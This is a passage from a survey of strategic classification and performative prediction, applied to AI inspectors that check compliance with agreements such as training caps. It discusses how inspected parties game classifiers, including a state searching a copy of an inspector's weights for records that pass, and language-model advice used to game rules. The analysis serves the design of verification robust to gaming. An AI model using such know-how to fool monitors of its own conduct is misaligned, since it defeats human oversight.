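The clearest errors came from the people and companies that knew least. The Kenyan participants who were not shown the rule seem to have guessed it wrongly, and the Ecuadorian companies that did not know the authority's figure seem to have underestimated it. More than a third of the companies that amended their returns after seeing the figure matched it exactly, and Nvidia's H20 came in 1.3 per cent below the limit. Five cases chosen from different fields cannot prove a general law, but they suggest that exact best responses are a better assumption for firms with professional staff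 and a published rule than for ordinary people. A state that had studied an inspector's weights would be more like Nvidia than like the Kenyan participants.

These cases also show how much detecting gaming depends on a second source of information. Zou had satellite data, Cao and colleagues had an older word list, and the makers of AI chips publish their specifications. In Ecuador, nobody had a full independent record of costs, so Carrillo and colleagues could infer that some of the added costs were false but could not tell which. An inspector whose only records came from the inspected party would find gaming even harder to detect.

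The inspectors in these cases were all simple: a comparison of two totals, a formula with three features, a filter, a list of words and a few numerical limits. A party could find a gap by reading the rule, but with a neural network it would have to search for one. The nearest thing to evidence on gaming a neural network comes from the published version of the study by Cao and colleagues, which also considers BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018. Once BERT was available, companies with more machine readers also began to file reports that it scored as less negative. BERT was small by current standards and scored only tone, but companies apparently adapted to it without needing a list of forbidden words.

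## What each side knows about the other, 2018 to 2026

In the 2016 model, Jury knows the cost of every change in features, and Contestant knows the classifier. Real institutions seldom know these costs, and many hide their rules. Later work covers cases in which one of the players knows less.

### Learning from responses

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* drops the assumption that Jury knows the costs, which can differ from one party to the next. In each round, the learner (Jury's usual name in this literature) commits to a linear classifier, and a party arrives. The learner never sees the party's true features or costs, only the features the party chose to show and, after the verdict, whether the party deserved to pass.

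This model assumes that only undeserving parties alter their features. The paper's example is a spam filter, which should not depend on legitimate senders gaming it too. The assumption also suits an agreement under which doctoring records is itself a breach.

The paper measures success by Stackelberg regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had by using the best single classifier throughout, taking into account how the parties would have responded to that classifier. The learner cannot calculate how a dishonest party would have reacted to a slightly different rule, so each round it nudges its classifier in a random direction and records the loss. Over many rounds, it learns from these losses which direction is better. The method works if doubling the size of a change to a party's features more than doubles the effort required, because otherwise the party might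 want to move its features without limit.

If a fixed share of the parties are dishonest, total regret over *n* rounds grows no faster than *n*^(3/4). The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks like *n*^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds, compared with four times as many if everyone were honest. A spam filter can process that many messages quickly, but an inspector with a few dozen cases a year can't. The inspected party would also have to consent to a rule that changes at random between inspections.

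### How gaming affects the number of examples

A classifier's makers can also learn from a batch of old cases. The number of cases they need depends on the VC dimension of the family of rules they choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the family can sort into pass and fail in every possible way. Thresholds on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because they can pass or fail any one operator but cannot pass the lower-scoring of two operators and fail the other. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of cases guarantees a good rule.

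*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* applies the same count to the verdicts parties receive after responding to the rule. The resulting strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any separable cost function, whatever the family of rules. For linear classifiers with *d* features, it is at most *d* + 1 if a given change costs the same from every starting point. This holds even when parties value a pass very differently, but the training examples must then record how much each party values it, and a state would conceal that information. If the cost of a change depends on the starting point, as it often does in forgery, the dimension can be infinite with only two features.

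Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, proved that gaming can make a very simple family unlearnable even if every party can move its score by the same fixed distance. A small version of their construction has two operators, with scores of 1⅓ and 2⅓, who can each move by up to a third of a point. There are four possible rules:

- Accept nothing.
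- Accept only a score of 1.1.
- Accept only a score of 2.01.
- Accept only scores of 1.11 and 2.11.

No score is acceptable under more than one rule, so if nobody gamed, a single correct acceptance would identify the rule. With gaming, the first operator can pass under the second and fourth rules, and the second operator under the third and fourth. All four combinations of verdicts are possible, so learning that one operator deserves to pass doesn't help determine whether the other does. With more decimal places, the same construction works for any number of operators.

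The trick depends on packing unlimited information into the decimals. Filmus and colleagues showed that learning becomes possible again if the rules and the possible moves both follow formulas of a fixed form that use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. Neural networks with the usual components meet this condition, as do most standard measures of distance. The guarantee is of limited practical help to an AI inspector, because the number of examples needed depends on the number of adjustable parameters, which can run to billions, and the most general version of the theorem gives no explicit figure. The guarantee also requires a formula for the possible moves, and nobody has one for a rival state's methods of forgery.

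### Counting the possible moves

Many forgeries are separate tricks rather than small shifts along a scale. A manipulation graph represents them as a network in which each point is a set of features and each link is a change a party can feasibly make. The maximum degree, Δ, is the largest number of changes available from any one point.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, use a star-shaped graph that is easy to restate in terms of inspections. Suppose operators keep records in a general format or in one of four special formats. They can convert records between the general format and any special format, but not directly between two special formats. The correct rule accepts exactly one special format, and the inspector does not know which. Operators that start with the general format or the accepted format are compliant, and those that start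 with one of the other three are violators.

The inspector can make three kinds of mistake:

- If it accepts general records, a violator can convert to that format and pass. Even if the inspector later learns that the operator was a violator, it cannot tell which special format the operator started from.
- If it accepts nothing, a compliant operator with general records fails. All four candidate rules would have passed this operator, so the mistake eliminates none of them.
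- If it accepts only a wrong special format, a violator that starts there passes, and the inspector can cross that format off.

Each mistake eliminates at most one candidate, so the inspector can make three mistakes before it finds the right rule. With 1,000 special formats, it can make 999. Without gaming, an inspector that follows the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 candidates.

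Ahmadi and colleagues proved that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes on such a graph. They also found a method that makes at most (Δ + 2) ln *N* mistakes on any graph if one of the *N* candidate rules is perfect. The method accepts a record if at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates would accept it. After a wrongful pass, it discards the candidates that accept that record. After a wrongful failure, it discards those that reject both the record and everything the party could have changed it into. With a million candidates and 1,000 possible moves, the limit is almost 14,000 mistakes, compared with 19 for majority voting without gaming.

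The learner needs to know the graph, but a variant of the method still works if the learner's graph includes impossible moves. An inspector can therefore list every forgery it can imagine, though this makes Δ larger. The guarantee does not cover forgeries missing from the list.

### What randomised learners gain

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) show in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that a learner cannot do better in the long run by drawing its classifier at random and showing the party the result before it responds. Once the number of rounds exceeds roughly Δ² (or a higher threshold for complex families of rules), the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to Δ for randomised learners, as it does for deterministic ones.

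Over shorter runs randomisation does help. One of their methods occasionally uses a classifier that passes everybody. Nobody has a reason to fake anything in such a round, so the learner sees a party's true features and can test every candidate rule on them. In the other rounds it picks a surviving candidate at random. If *p* is the probability of a pass-everybody round, the expected number of mistakes in *T* rounds is at most

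*pT* + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) ln *N*.

With 1,000 candidates and the value of *p* that Hutton and colleagues recommend, the bound allows about 228 mistakes in 2,000 rounds. It allows 16.6 in 20 rounds, so it guarantees very little over short periods. An inspector that announced a free pass would also encourage the violation it was meant to deter. These models avoid that problem only because they fix each party's conduct in advance.

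### Few parties and few confirmed violations

All these learning methods, and their mistake bounds, depend on the inspector finding out the right answer after each verdict. An inspector that never learns it passed a forged record cannot eliminate the rule that let the record through. In the example with four formats, it could keep accepting the wrong format forever.

The sample-size results also assume that the training cases and the future cases come from the same population. A handful of states, each with its own methods and motives, hardly fits that assumption. Even if it did, a few confirmed violations would establish very little. An inspector who detects 75 per cent of violations would catch all ten in a sample of ten about one time in eighteen, so a perfect record on ten cases is compatible with missing a quarter of all violations. Confirmed violations are also probably easier than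 average to detect.

The bounds are more useful as advice on designing an agreement. Learning becomes harder as the number of possible moves grows, and the parties can reduce that number, for example by prescribing a single record format or sealing the meters. This seems better than waiting for the inspector to learn from its mistakes.

### When hiding the rule backfires

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines secrecy as a defence against gaming. The institution uses a classifier designed to account for gaming but does not publish it, so parties estimate the rule from other people's results and respond to their estimate. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when parties respond to the estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. If the difference is positive, the institution would make fewer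 errors by publishing the rule.

The running example shows how hiding a rule can hurt or help. A pass adds 2 to an operator's payoff, each faked point subtracts 1, and operators with honest scores above 5 comply. Suppose all operators make the same error about the threshold.

| What operators believe | Wrong verdicts, true threshold 7 | Wrong verdicts, true threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The true threshold | none | 20% |
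| Half a point too low | 20% | none |
| Half a point too high | 5% | 15% |

When the threshold is 7, complying operators whose true scores are below 7 and who think the threshold is 6.5 fake too few points, and all of them fail. They would also fail if they thought it was 6.99, so a tiny error about the rule can produce a large error in the verdicts. When the threshold is 5, the same kind of mistake causes only violators to fail, and the price of opacity is negative.

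Ghalme and colleagues proved that whenever hiding the rule changes a verdict, it turns a pass into a failure. Hiding the rule therefore increases the institution's errors if most of the affected parties deserve to pass. It is enough to guarantee this that the share of parties whose verdict changes is more than twice the published classifier's error rate, a condition that does not require knowing which parties deserve to pass. An institution with a very accurate published classifier has little to gain from secrecy, because nearly everyone who passes deserves to.

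They tested this on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a US lending platform, using the 2016 algorithm and simulated responses. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few other results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the deserving ones who would have passed under a published rule failed. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true features, but nearly all her contacts on the platform had been refused. She misjudged the rule from their results, changed her application and was refused too.

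Hiding the rule can also make it harder for the institution to learn. Under a public rule, a party that cannot pass has no reason to change anything, so the learner can assume that anyone who fails has shown their true features. Under a hidden rule, that party may have changed its features in a way it wrongly expected to work. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled parties that respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, where each step back in time multiplies a classifier's weight by *γ*. In some cases, hiding the current classifier multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 if *γ* is 0.9. In others, it multiplies that number by the number of different feature sets that parties can disguise as the same one. Both results are for deterministic learners.

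### Revealing part of the rule

An institution can also disclose partial information about its classifier. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that parties share a belief about how likely each possible classifier is. The institution then releases a list of classifiers that must include the real one, and the parties rule out the rest.

In one of their examples, scores range evenly from 0 to 2 and only people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Passing is worth 1 and each point of movement costs 1. The best public threshold is 2, but everyone above 1 gains by moving up to it, so only 55 per cent of verdicts are right. The institution does better if it keeps the threshold at 2 but confirms only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and people think 1.8 has a 90 per cent chance and 2 a 10 per cent chance. Moving from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2 and raises the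 perceived chance of passing by just 0.1, so unqualified people stop at 1.8 and fail. Qualified people need to move at most 0.1 to reach 2, so they do and pass. Every verdict is then correct.

The institution has said nothing false, but its success depends on not correcting a mistaken belief. Repeated use would probably correct that belief, and a state that had examined the classifier would never have held it. Cohen and colleagues also showed that finding the best list to release is NP-hard when the parties' beliefs can take any form.

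### Verdicts by lottery

A rule can be fully public and still leave the verdict uncertain. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies classifiers that publish a probability of passing for each set of features. In its simplest example, half the population is qualified, the other half can imitate them at a cost of 0.5, and a pass is worth 1. Every deterministic rule is right half the time. If the institution instead accepts people with unqualified features with probability 0.5, imitation gains them no more than it costs, so nobody imitates and accuracy rises to 75 per cent.

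They also counted the effort that qualified people waste on gaming. For a broad class of cost functions, they proved that some classifier under which nobody changes their features achieves the best balance of accuracy and wasted effort. Under that classifier, a person's probability of passing rises so slowly that improving it is never worth the effort.

In the running example, the probability of passing could rise evenly from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 6. An extra point then adds 0.5 to the probability, which is worth 1, the same as the cost of faking the point. Nobody fakes anything, and 5 per cent of verdicts are wrong on average. A threshold of 7 would produce fewer wrong verdicts, but if complying operators refuse to doctor their records, every threshold gets at least 20 per cent of verdicts wrong.

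It also depends heavily on knowing what a pass is worth. If a pass is worth 6, the probability of passing must rise more slowly, from 0 at 2 to 1 at 8, and 15 per cent of verdicts are wrong. If the inspector wrongly thinks a pass is worth only 2 and keeps the steeper lottery, every operator above 0 will fake its way to 6 and pass.

An institution has a motive to abandon the lottery too. Once nobody is faking, it knows everyone's true score and could apply a threshold of 5 with no errors. Braverman and Garg proved that every randomised rule that beats the best deterministic one has this weakness, which Maschler's announced inspection rate shares. They suggest making the features themselves noisier, since an institution that only ever receives blurred information cannot go back on its promise to ignore the details. They give examples in which added noise improves accuracy. (Noise in the parties'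 responses also affects whether a repeatedly retrained model settles down.)

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, proved more generally that the best randomised classifier is at least as accurate as the best deterministic one, and that it can be learned from examples at least as fast in the long run. Their result assumes that parties are drawn from a fixed population. Ahmadi and colleagues found that when an adversary chooses which party comes next, the learner's errors still grow in proportion to Δ if the randomly drawn classifier stays secret until parties have responded. When no candidate rule is perfect, drawing the classifier first and showing it to the party removes that factor from their bounds.

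For an international agreement, the more immediate objection is political. A government would be unlikely to accept a formal finding of violation that depended on a coin toss, even a fair one, but it might accept a lottery to decide which records get a closer look.

### Imperfect responses and advice from language models

People can see a classifier's rule and still misjudge it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) told people how much weight a classifier put on each feature and asked how they would respond. People tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger with more features or very unequal weights. Some people also put too much effort into whichever feature started lowest.

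The theoretical part of the paper shows that clumsy gaming can harm the institution. If qualified people misjudge the rule and do too little to pass, while unqualified people overshoot and pass, the institution does worse than it would if everyone were perfectly rational.

Applicants can now ask a language model for help. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared the theoretical best response with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school admissions, personal income and public assistance. The models received a description of the situation but not the decision rule, and had to divide each person's effort among the features.

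On average, the advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical response did, and GPT-5's advice raised them more in two settings. The models spread effort more evenly across features than the theory did, and their advice varied more from person to person. GPT-5's average allocations were closer to the theory than those of the older models, and all three models were closer when there were fewer features.

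The measure on which the advice beat the theory ignores how much effort people spent, so the advice may not have been better overall. The theoretical people also worked from a simplified estimate of the rule. Still, the result suggests that the average response of a party with AI advice may not be far from what the theoretical models assume, even if the party has never seen the rule. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and much stronger language models have appeared since. The study also gave the language models a much easier task than searching an inspector's weights for the record that passes with the least effort.

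### How much an inspector could keep secret

Secrecy could help an AI inspector more than it helps the lender in the study by Ghalme and colleagues. Hiding a rule does harm when deserving parties have to game it to pass but guess it wrong. If complying operators can pass with honest records, as they can at a threshold of 5, only forgers have to guess the rule.

A state that must consent to the inspector is unlikely to let it stay secret. Borrowers learn about credit scoring from friends, websites and occasional campaigns, such as a German project that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score. Even after seeing 4,096 examples, simulated loan applicants had an inaccurate estimate of the rule. A state with a private copy of the inspector would not need to estimate the rule.

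The models in which parties know the classifier therefore fit this case better than they fit consumer lending, where that assumption is often false. The assumption that Jury knows the costs fits this case less well than it fits lending. A domestic regulator that imposes an inspector on firms that have not examined it is closer to the lender. It would need to ensure that honest records pass unaltered, because otherwise compliant firms might fail by guessing wrong about what the inspector accepts.

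## Performative prediction, 2020

Most models of strategic classification stop once the parties have responded to a rule, but real institutions go on to collect new data and retrain. An AI inspector would probably go through many versions too, each trained partly on cases that earlier versions had influenced. Performative prediction is a theory of this loop, and it covers forecasts that change people's behavior as well as rules that people game.

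The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would cause economic activity that made the forecast wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 with an argument that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell in a survey, *Performative Prediction*. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast *p*, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If *R* is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, where *R*(*p*) = *p*, and a forecast at that point comes true. The argument gives no practical way to find that point, and it can fail if *R* jumps.

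### A model that changes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the problem into machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, which first appeared in 2020. In ordinary training, a developer has a fixed distribution of cases and looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of cases that appears once a model with parameters *θ* is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases it brings about:

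PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The parameters appear twice in the performative risk because they determine both the predictions and the cases. A model can therefore be good in two senses. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

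Developers can test for stability by deploying a model, collecting data and checking whether retraining on that data would change the model. Optimality is much harder to confirm, because it depends on how people would have reacted to models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it, even if a better one exists.

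The map takes the model's exact parameters as input, as if everyone affected could read them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as unrealistic for most situations, because institutions usually keep their models private. The assumption is much more realistic for a state that examined an inspector before consenting to it. The map also depends only on the current model and not on earlier ones, a restriction that later work relaxes.

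### Strategic classification as a special case

In strategic classification, the distribution map *D*(*θ*) gives the population's distribution of features and labels after each party has changed its features in best response to the classifier while keeping its true label. The Stackelberg solution, Jury's best rule when it moves first, is then the performative optimum by definition.

In the running example, the model is a single threshold, and the optimum is the error-free threshold of 7. An inspector that starts at 5 and only retrains will not reach it, even if it learns afterwards who really complied. With the threshold at 5, all the records showing exactly 5 come from violators, so the threshold that best fits the new data is just above 5. Operators then fake their records to meet the new threshold, and the inspector has to raise it again. This stops at 6, the bottom of the range from 6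 to 7 that Milli and colleagues' equilibrium gives when neither side can commit. Every threshold in that range is stable, so retraining leaves the inspector at 6, where a tenth of all verdicts are still wrong.

### A signal that weakens with use

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the outcome *Y* is 1 with probability

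½ + *μX* + *εθX*.

The model predicts this probability as ½ + *θX*, so *θ* is the weight it gives to the feature. *μ* is the strength of the signal when *θ* is zero, and *ε* is the feedback from the model's reliance on the signal. If *ε* is negative, relying on the signal weakens it.

Let *μ* be 0.2 and *ε* be −0.2. Suppose *Y* = 1 means that a data centre is breaking a cap on training, and *X* = +1 means that its power draw has the rhythm typical of training. Before any inspector uses this clue, 70 per cent of the sites with the rhythm are violators, compared with 30 per cent of those without it. As the inspector gives the rhythm more weight, violators try harder to hide it.

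With squared error as the loss, the weight that best fits the data produced after deploying a model with weight *θ* is 0.2 − 0.2*θ*. The first model, trained on old records, has a weight of 0.2. Repeated retraining changes this to 0.16, then 0.168, then 0.1664, and the weights approach 1/6. At 1/6, the model predicts that 66.7 per cent of sites with the rhythm are violators, which matches the actual share.

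The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4*θ* + 1.4*θ*², which is lowest at *θ* = 1/7. The optimal model predicts violations at 64.3 per cent of sites with the rhythm, while the true figure is 67.1 per cent. It does better by relying on the rhythm a little less than the data justify, because violators then have less reason to hide it. Here this lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.2222 to 0.2214. In general, the stable weight is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal one is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), so the gap between them grows with the feedback.

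### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which retraining settles down. It uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The shift is the average distance one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other, using the most efficient plan.
- The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
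- The strong convexity *γ* is a minimum curvature. At a distance *d* from the best model, the slope of the average loss is at least *γd*.

If *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

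The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, *θ* and *φ*:

1. If the models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most *εd*.
2. Retraining on the data from *φ* gives a new model, *G*(*φ*). The average loss on those data has zero slope at *G*(*φ*), because that is its lowest point. (A slightly longer argument covers a lowest point at the edge of the permitted range.)
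3. On the data from *θ*, the slope at *G*(*φ*) may no longer be zero, but smoothness keeps it to at most *βεd*.
4. Strong convexity means that a point with such a small slope is within *βεd*/*γ* of the lowest point, which for these data is *G*(*θ*).
5. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this is less than 1, repeated retraining brings all starting models together at a single fixed point.

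In the coin example, the factor is 0.2. The weights 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168 are alternately above and below 1/6, by 1/30, 1/150 and 1/750.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every performative optimum lies within 2*Lε*/*γ* of every stable model, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. Suppose the two models are a distance *d* apart. On the stable model's data, switching to the optimum adds at least *γd*²/2 to the average loss. The switch also changes the data, which can reduce the loss by at most *Lεd*. The optimum must do at least as well overall, so *γd*²/2 is at most *Lεd*, which gives the bound. When people's responses are weak, a developer who keeps retraining therefore ends up close to the best possible model.

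Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. If the loss is convex but has no minimum curvature, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however low the sensitivity is. If the sensitivity is too high, retraining can diverge. In one example, the model predicts a number *θ* and the outcome is 1 + *εθ*. With *ε* = 1.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and ever larger numbers.

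These conditions exclude many practical classifiers. The loss in the running example counts wrong verdicts, so it is neither smooth nor convex. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights either, so the theorem does not apply directly to an AI inspector.

### A forecast that prevents what it predicts

In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, no stable model exists. The model predicts a single number *θ* between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if *θ* is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In terms of the 1954 argument, the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

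They don't interpret these numbers, but one can read *θ* as an agency's forecast of the probability of a violation. A forecast of ½ or more brings inspectors, and a party that expects inspectors complies. If the agency is certain of a violation, the party complies and the forecast is wrong. The agency retrains its model on this outcome and forecasts no violation. It then sends no inspectors, the party violates, and the next model again forecasts a violation with certainty. The same instability led both sides of the inspection game to randomise, but here it arises even though the agency only wants to forecast well.

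The performative optimum is a constant forecast of ½, which is just high enough to bring inspectors. The party therefore always complies, and the squared error is ¼. A constant forecast of 1 would prevent violations just as well, but its squared error would be 1, the largest possible.

The agency could also randomise its forecasts. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who randomises can always match outcomes on average, even if people's response to the forecasts jumps. The result assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not features. In the inspection story, the agency could forecast exactly ½ half the time and slightly less than ½ otherwise. The party would then violate in half of all periods, almost exactly as the forecasts predict on average. The squared error would again be about ¼, so by this measure the random forecasts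 are about as good as the constant forecast of ½, which prevents every violation.

The convergence theorem excludes such jumps by requiring low sensitivity. That may be reasonable for a hundred thousand borrowers, since a slight change to a credit formula affects only a few of their decisions. But an inspector may face a single government deciding whether to run a forbidden project. A slight change to the inspector will usually leave that decision unchanged and occasionally reverse it, so a jump seems to model this case better than a smooth response.

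### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a public credit data set. Their sample had 18,357 people, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted on a loan, and ten features for each person. In the simulation, applicants could change three features: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Changing them did not affect whether an applicant would default. The lender used logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with an added term that made the loss strongly convex.

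Each applicant wanted a lower predicted risk but faced a penalty for changing features that grew with the square of the change. The best response was to shift each changeable feature by *ε* times the weight the lender gave it. The sensitivity *ε* therefore measured how easy it was to game the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when *ε* was low and diverged when it was high. In a version with only two features, retraining settled close to the performative optimum when *ε* was low, but the models swung back and forth when it was high.

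Only the lowest sensitivity tested, 0.01, met the theorem's condition for full retraining. The features had a standard deviation of 1, so an applicant facing a weight of 1 would barely game that feature, moving it by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The theorem therefore guarantees very little when applicants can easily forge their records, though the method was more robust in practice. A variant that adjusts the model by one small step per round converged at low sensitivities, even though none of them met the stricter condition for that variant.

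The applicants' records were real, but a formula generated their responses, as is typical of the field. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of real models and recording the data that followed. They point out that this could be very expensive or even unethical, and would reveal the map only for the models deployed. An inspecting side would have the same difficulty, and could hardly deploy bad inspectors just to see how a rival state reacted.

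### Accuracy is not deterrence

Performative risk usually measures errors, but an inspector mainly wants compliance. Suppose one inspector flags every record it reads. A party fails whether or not it complies, so it violates if it gains anything by doing so, and every flag is correct. Another inspector recognises violations so reliably that every party complies, and it passes them all. Both inspectors have zero error and are performatively stable, even though every party violates under the first and complies under the second.

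Retraining could also ruin a good inspector. Once everybody complies, the new data contain no violations, and a model that passes everything fits them perfectly. The data therefore give the makers no reason to prefer the reliable detector. If they deployed the model that passes everything, a party that had studied it could break the rules without being caught. To prevent this, the makers would have to keep testing the inspector on old or artificial violations, even after years without a real one.

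Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a model can achieve low performative risk by learning, which means fitting the current data well, or by steering, which means using the model to shift the data so that it is easier to predict. In the 2016 model of strategic classification, an institution cannot steer conduct, because who deserves to pass is already fixed. When conduct is a choice, an institution can make prediction easier by getting most people to behave the same way, and accuracy alone gives it no reason to prefer good behaviour.

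Penn's *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) gives an example in which the most accurate rule discourages compliance. Each person decides whether to comply, and the classifier sees only a noisy score, which averages 1 for those who comply and 0 for those who don't, with a standard deviation of 1. Passing is worth 5 more than failing. The cost of complying varies between people and averages 0.75, and about 23 per cent of people would comply without any incentive. A person complies if the cost is at most 5 times the resulting increase in their chance of passing.

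The first two rows of the table are Penn's results for the most accurate rule of each type. The third row applies the same formulas to the threshold that produces the most compliance, which is where the two score distributions cross.

| Who passes | Share that complies | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores below −1.4 | 13% | 80% |
| Scores above −0.1 | 81% | 79% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 88% | 69% |

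The first rule passes only the people who look least compliant. It fails nearly everyone, and complying slightly reduces a person's chance of passing, so some people who would otherwise have complied violate instead. Most people then violate and fail, and those verdicts are correct. The last rule deters violations best because it creates the largest gap between compliers' and violators' chances of passing. But it fails 31 per cent of the people who comply, and a government might well refuse an inspector with that rate of false alarms.

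*Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) gives an even starker example, in which a rule with 87 per cent accuracy and 7 per cent compliance beats one with 85 per cent accuracy and 91 per cent compliance. No state would knowingly sign an agreement that passed only the most suspicious records. A milder version of the same perverse incentive would be harder to notice inside a neural network optimised for accuracy. Ordinary retraining does not search for such rules, because it treats the current data as fixed. The danger arises when the network's makers account for how conduct will respond but still aim only for accuracy.

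Penn and Patty proved that a designer will never choose a rule that discourages compliance if two conditions hold. First, whatever the verdict, the designer must like compliance at least as much as violation. Second, for at least one of those two kinds of conduct, the designer must not prefer a wrong verdict to a right one. A designer who values only accuracy does not meet the first condition, because they would rather catch a violator than wrongly accuse someone who complied. To meet it, an inspecting side would have to regard a false alarm as no worse than a caught violation. This is close to Maschler's assumption that an inspector prefers compliance to a caught violation, but it could be hard to accept if one false accusation might end the agreement.

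They then added a third choice, cheating, which partly imitates compliance at a lower cost. Under standard assumptions about the scores, the best rule may have two cut-offs and pass only the scores between them or only those outside them. In some cases such a rule makes cheating unattractive, so people either comply or violate openly, which makes the scores more informative. An AI inspector might have reason to distrust records that look too good. But the result assumes that a cheat's score depends partly on luck, and a party with a copy of the inspector could adjust its records until they passed.

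The loss in Perdomo and colleagues' framework does not have to measure accuracy. An inspecting side could choose a loss that counts violations and look for the inspector that leads to the fewest. But to calculate that loss, it would need to know how many violations occurred, including those the inspector missed.

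## When retraining settles and what it settles on, 2021 to 2026

The 2020 convergence theorem assumes that the population reacts weakly and smoothly to each new model and forgets earlier ones, and that the loss has a minimum curvature. An AI inspector retrained on the records of a few large states would probably violate all of these conditions. Later papers explored what happens without each of them.

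### Parties that move exactly far enough

A perfectly informed party facing a pass-or-fail rule should rationally either move exactly to the boundary or stay where it is. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that a population of such parties always produces jumps in the data if any of them game the rule, with records piling up at the threshold and leaving a gap just below it.

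Real data often look smoother. US credit scores from 2003 have no visible jump at 620, although many lenders used that score as a cutoff. New York's high school exam scores did have jumps until 2012, because teachers marking the exams raised some pupils' scores to just over the pass mark. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed the grading. The teachers knew the rule exactly and controlled the score, and a government that writes its own records and holds a copy of the inspector is in much the same position.

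The jumps make stability fragile. In the running example, retraining stops at a threshold of 6 if every operator fakes whenever it pays, but it never stops if one operator in ten, chosen at random, never fakes. At a threshold of 6, the only operators with records between 5 and 6 are ones that never fake. All of them comply, so the inspector can reduce its errors on the current data by going back to 5. But then violators with honest scores above 3 fake a score of 5 and pass, so retraining raises the threshold again. It reaches about 5.95, falls back to 5 and repeats the cycle. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of populations with one feature, no stable threshold exists if some randomly chosen parties never respond and the rest respond perfectly.

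A similar cycle occurs if violators are willing to doctor their records but complying operators aren't. The threshold climbs from 5 to 6 and drops back, and a fifth of all verdicts are wrong throughout.

Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed a "noisy response" model instead. Each party misjudges the classifier by a random amount and responds optimally to the rule it believes in. Some parties undershoot and fail while others overshoot, which spreads the pile at the threshold into a smooth hump. A threshold that is stable at least against small adjustments then always exists, even if some parties never respond. The most accurate threshold is also never higher than under perfect responses, and it is sometimes lower, which reduces the burden on deserving parties.

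The response is smoother when the parties misjudge the rule more. If their errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, moving the threshold by a distance *d* changes at most a share *d*/(2*σ*) of the records. For a move of 0.1, this limit is 10 per cent if *σ* is half a point. If *σ* is a hundredth of a point, the formula gives 500 per cent, which sets no limit because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. A state that had rehearsed against the inspector's weights would have a *σ* close to zero.

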